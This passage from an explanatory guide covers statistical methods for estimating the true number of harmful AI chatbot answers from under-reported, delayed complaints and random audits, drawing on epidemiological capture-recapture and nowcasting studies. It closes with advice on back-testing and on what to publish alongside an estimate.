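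The average reporting probability can change when the mix of harms changes, even if users report each kind of harm at the same rate as before. In an earlier example, users reported half of 100 serious harms and 5 per cent of 900 minor ones, an average of 9.5 per cent. If the company then halves the serious harms, it receives 70 reports instead of 95. Dividing 70 by 0.095 gives an estimate of 737 harms, a fall of 26 per cent, but the true number is 950, a fall of only 5 per cent. Separate estimates for serious and minor harms would avoid this error.

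### What a small continuing audit adds

Suppose reviewers also read 500 of the 10,000 high-scored answers each week. In the older week, the high-scored answers contained about 62 per cent of all harms. If that share still holds, reviewers should find about 12 harmful answers for a recent-week total of 400 harms, 25 for 800, and 49 for 1,600. Finding 25 would fit a total of roughly 520 to 1,200 harms, making both 400 and 1,600 unlikely.

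This audit would miss a new fault in answers that the predictor scores as safe. Reading another 500 low-scored answers a week would total 4,000 after eight weeks, as many as in the original audit. A sudden fault in those answers could still go unnoticed for some time.

When an audit and complaints cover the same week, the company can combine them directly. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, study a stream of voluntary reports that records only positive cases, alongside a random sample that records both positives and negatives. In terms of AI outputs, their estimate is:

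total harms = confirmed complaints + outputs without a complaint × share of audited outputs without a complaint that were harmful

They applied it to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospitals had reported 64 confirmed recurrences, which left 965 patients with no confirmed report. A random sample of 200 patients included 188 of those 965, and 19 of the 188 had had a recurrence. The estimate is therefore 64 + 965 × 19/188 = 161.5 recurrences, with a 95 per cent interval of 130 to 204. The random sample alone gave 159.5, with an interval of 118 to 210 by a comparable method, and the overlap method gave 159.0, with an interval of 120 to 263.

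The reports helped because they covered about 40 per cent of the recurrences. For rare harms, the variance falls by roughly the share of harms that people report. If only 5 per cent of harmed customers complained, adding their complaints would reduce the audit's standard error from 360 to about 350. Complaints are therefore most useful for weeks that nobody audits.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets conditions for such a random sample. Investigators should notify the people they select only after voluntary reporting has closed, so that selection doesn't affect who reports. They must also link each result to any voluntary report, and almost everyone selected must be reachable. An AI company that contacted customers during the waiting period might prompt extra complaints.

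### A joint model of harm, reporting and delay

With many weeks of data, a company can fit one statistical model instead of doing each step separately. Stoner and Economou (2019), in *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data*, set out such a model by adding delays to an earlier one for under-reporting, described in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018). Applied to AI outputs, it has three layers:

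1. **Harm.** The number of harms in a week follows a negative binomial distribution, whose mean is exposure × harm rate.
2. **Reporting.** Each harm eventually leads to a complaint with some reporting probability, so the final complaint count follows a binomial distribution.
3. **Delay.** The complaints divide among the possible delays. The share at each delay varies randomly around its expected value.

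An audit adds a fourth layer, in which the number of harmful outputs reviewers find depends on the harm rate and how many outputs they read. A Bayesian fit then estimates all the unknowns together from the data and the *prior*, the analyst's assumptions before seeing the data. The method of Wilsens and colleagues has no reporting layer because it assumes every event is eventually reported.

The random variation in the third layer matters. Stoner and Economou tested the delay part of their model on dengue cases in Rio de Janeiro. Its 95 per cent intervals for the share of cases reported in the first and second weeks contained just over 95 per cent of the observations with the random variation, and less than two-thirds without it.

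The data inform some parts of the model much better than others.

| Quantity | Informed by | What the prior has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Delay distribution | Dated complaints | Share arriving after the longest recorded delay |
| Harm rate × reporting probability | Final complaint counts | Very little |
| Harm rate in audited weeks | Audit | Reviewers' error rates, unless experts recheck the verdicts |
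| Reporting probability in audited weeks | Audit and complaints together | Little, if the audit finds enough harms |
| Reporting probability in other weeks | No direct evidence | How far it can move between audits |

The last row determines how quickly an audit goes out of date. If the reporting probability typically drifts up or down by 10 per cent of its value each month, drift alone gives an audit's estimate of that probability a relative standard error of about 24 per cent after six months and 35 per cent after a year.

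For an infectious disease, researchers can sometimes estimate the reporting probability from reports alone. Slater and Bebeziqi (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, use a model in which each week's cases cause some of the next week's. Missing reports weaken the correlation between successive counts in a predictable way, so the counts indicate how many reports are missing. This does not hold for some more flexible versions of the model. One customer's wrong refund answer does not usually cause another's, so complaints about AI outputs don't provide this information.

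Slater and Bebeziqi also warn against simply dividing a series by a known reporting probability, because this corrects the average but exaggerates the fluctuations. If an average of 800 harms happen independently each week, the weekly number typically varies by about 28. If 5% of them are reported, the number of complaints averages 40 and varies by about 6.3, which becomes 126 harms after dividing by 0.05. The corrected series would appear to fluctuate more than four times as much as the harm itself.

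### How the prior can dominate the result

*A Bayesian Spatiotemporal Model to Estimate Disease Burden Using Hospital-Based Active Surveillance* (Strong, Muñoz-Zanzi and Ward, 2026) addresses nearly the same problem as the chatbot company's. Puerto Rico's official reports miss many cases of leptospirosis, a bacterial disease. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tested 406 patients with unexplained fever at four hospitals, and 16 had at least one positive result. Only one of the 16 appeared in the official reports.

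The model estimated that a typical hospital's official reports captured 22 per cent of cases, with an interval of 12 to 40 per cent. Strong and colleagues applied the results to the official counts for 2022 and 2023, which raised the rates from 8 and 9 cases per 100,000 people to about 35 in both years, with intervals of roughly 20 to 65. Different assumptions about the accuracy of the tests gave estimates of 40 and 28 for 2022.

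The researchers acknowledge that their estimates depend partly on the prior because the two sources overlap so little. They also assume that reporting had not changed since the hospital study. They point out that errors in the capture probability matter most when few cases are reported. Using 5 per cent instead of 10 doubles the estimate, while 70 instead of 75 per cent barely changes it. The capture probability for AI complaints is probably at the low end of this range.

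In their simulations with 10 per cent of cases reported, raw counts would be about 90 per cent too low. The model reduced this bias to about 10 per cent with a loose prior and 5 per cent with a tight one. But they centred every prior for the capture probability on its true value, so these results do not show what happens when the prior is wrong.

A joint model can also give too much weight to the larger source. *Interoperability of statistical models in pandemic preparedness* (2021) describes one week of COVID-19 testing in London in January 2021. A random survey found 101 infections among 3,778 people, which implied that 2.7 per cent of the population was infected (interval 2.2 to 3.2). The official testing programme, which concentrated on people at higher risk, had 87 times as many tests. Fitting both sources together gave an estimate of 1.4 per cent (interval 1.1 to 1.6), because the model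 of who got tested was inaccurate and the official tests were so numerous that they outweighed the survey.

The researchers *cut* the flow of information by estimating the infection rate from the survey alone, then using that rate to estimate the bias in the official tests. The three-step calculation for the chatbot does the same, because it takes the 1,295 harms from the audit and uses complaints only to extend the result to another week. The London survey was also imperfect, since more than three-quarters of the people invited did not take part.

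Irons and Raftery (2021), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Infections from Deaths, Confirmed Cases, Tests, and Random Surveys*, calibrated a model using surveys in Indiana and Ohio, then applied it to every US state. A company that applied one chatbot's reporting probability to another product would be extrapolating in a similar way, with less reason to expect the probabilities to match.

### When bounds are more useful than a point estimate

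Suppose a company has 40 confirmed complaints about 1,000,000 outputs, and an audit of 3,000 random outputs from the same week found no harm. There were at least 40 harms and, by the 3/n rule, probably no more than 1,000. A joint model would produce a most likely number, but where it fell between 40 and 1,000 would depend mainly on the prior. Publishing the two bounds is more informative because readers can see which evidence supports each one.

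If the company has no audit and thinks the reporting probability could be from 0.1 to 20 per cent, 40 complaints could represent from 200 to 40,000 harms. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, as it does here. The company can still publish the 40 complaints as a minimum.

### Replaying old nowcasts

A *back-test* checks how well a method would have worked in the past. The company chooses a set of past dates before looking at any results, then does the following for each date:

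1. It rebuilds the complaints log as it stood that day, from dated rows or saved snapshots.
2. It runs the nowcast with the settings it would have used then.
3. It compares each estimate with the final count, once the waiting period has ended.

The company should calculate the bias and the interval coverage separately for each age of output, because good estimates for older weeks can hide bad ones for the newest. Invented results for 50 dates might look like this:

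| Age of outputs | Average estimate | Average final count | Bias | 95 per cent intervals containing the final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 46 | 40 | +15 per cent | 41 of 50 |
| 2 weeks | 42 | 40 | +5 per cent | 45 of 50 |
| 3 weeks | 40 | 40 | 0 | 48 of 50 |

The company should widen its one-week intervals and find out why those estimates are too high. The two-week result could easily be due to chance. The company could set the width with the method in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (2026), which makes a chain-ladder estimate and bases its uncertainty on the errors of past nowcasts.

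Bias can also change direction. In the New York City back-test by Greene and colleagues, estimates were mostly too high until mid-May 2020 and mostly too low at the end of May, as reporting delays changed. In a single average, these errors would partly cancel out. In August 2020, the health department switched to a negative binomial distribution, adjusted its window to recent delays and stopped showing estimates for weekends.

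*Joint Bayesian Nowcasting of Severe Acute Respiratory Illness and COVID‐19 Positives* (Halliday, Stoner and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger back-test in Brazil, with 20 dates in each of 27 regions. The model estimated together how many patients were in hospital with severe respiratory illness and how many of them tested positive for COVID-19. For the current week's respiratory cases, its average error was 57, compared with 81 for the Bayesian smoothing method that New York had used.

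Halliday and colleagues had no snapshots of the Brazilian database to show when each positive COVID-19 result first appeared in it, so they ran the test under two assumed delays. The average error for COVID-19 cases was 26.5 under the shorter delay and 32.1 under the longer one. A company that overwrites its complaints log would have to make similar assumptions.

### Testing the harm rate

A nowcast can pass every back-test while the estimated harm rate is badly wrong, because the final count includes only the harms that customers reported. Testing the harm rate requires audited cases. The company can use one audited week to predict the harms in another week from that week's complaints, then compare the prediction with the second week's audit. This test is weak for rare harms. If both audits are as imprecise as the one in the example, a single comparison would detect only errors of a factor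 of about 2.4 or more. Repeating the comparison over several audited weeks would reveal smaller errors, provided they go in the same direction.

The alternative is to simulate reports from a known number of harms. *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* (2025) generates true infections, gives them random delays, and removes some at random to represent under-reporting. *Joint Modeling of Two Stochastic Processes* (2026) varies both the share of periods with nearly complete reporting and the reporting rate in the others. A company could simulate harms in the same way and check how often its intervals contain the true number.

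The simulations should include cases where the model's assumptions are false. For example, if there were 1,600 harms and each had a 2.5 per cent chance of being reported, they would produce about 40 complaints. A model with a prior tightly centred on a 5 per cent reporting probability would estimate only about 800 harms, even with a perfect nowcast. Simulations can measure how large such an error would be, but only audits can detect whether it is happening.

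### What to publish with the estimate

A reader should be able to repeat the calculation and replace any assumption. For the recent week, the company would publish at least the following:

| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Harm and unit | Answers judged harmful, with the version of the definition used |
| Exposure | 1,000,000 answers, with dates and model version |
| Complaints | 18 confirmed after two weeks; 40 expected after five, with an interval of at least 26 to 54 |
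| Audit | 5,000 answers from an older week, 82 of them harmful; 1,295 harms estimated (830 to 2,600) |
| Reviewers' accuracy | Assumed perfect, or the results of expert rechecks |
| Reporting probability | 5 per cent, measured in the older week |
| Estimate | 800 harms, or 0.08 per cent; 400 to 1,900 if reporting has not changed |
| Sensitivity | 290 to 2,400 if reporting may have changed by a factor of 2 |
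| Past performance | Bias and coverage by age of output, and any comparison with a later audit |
| Left out | Complaints after five weeks, and harms that reviewers cannot recognise from the text |

The company should also keep every published version, so that others can check old estimates against later evidence. Several results would show that the method has stopped working:

- **Too many misses.** Of twenty independent 95 per cent intervals, about one should miss the final count. Four or more misses would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.
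- **Errors in one direction.** A run of final counts above the estimates suggests that complaints now arrive more slowly than the nowcast assumes.
- **A conflicting audit.** If a new audit's interval does not overlap the predicted range, the reporting probability has probably changed, or reviewers have begun to apply the definition differently.
- **An impossible reporting probability.** If a group has more confirmed complaints than estimated harms, the audit has missed harms, or the company has counted some complaints twice or assigned them to the wrong group.
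- **An estimate that follows the prior.** If doubling the assumed reporting probability halves the estimated harms, as it does in a week with no audit, the data contain no independent evidence about the level of harm. The company should then publish a range or commission a new audit.
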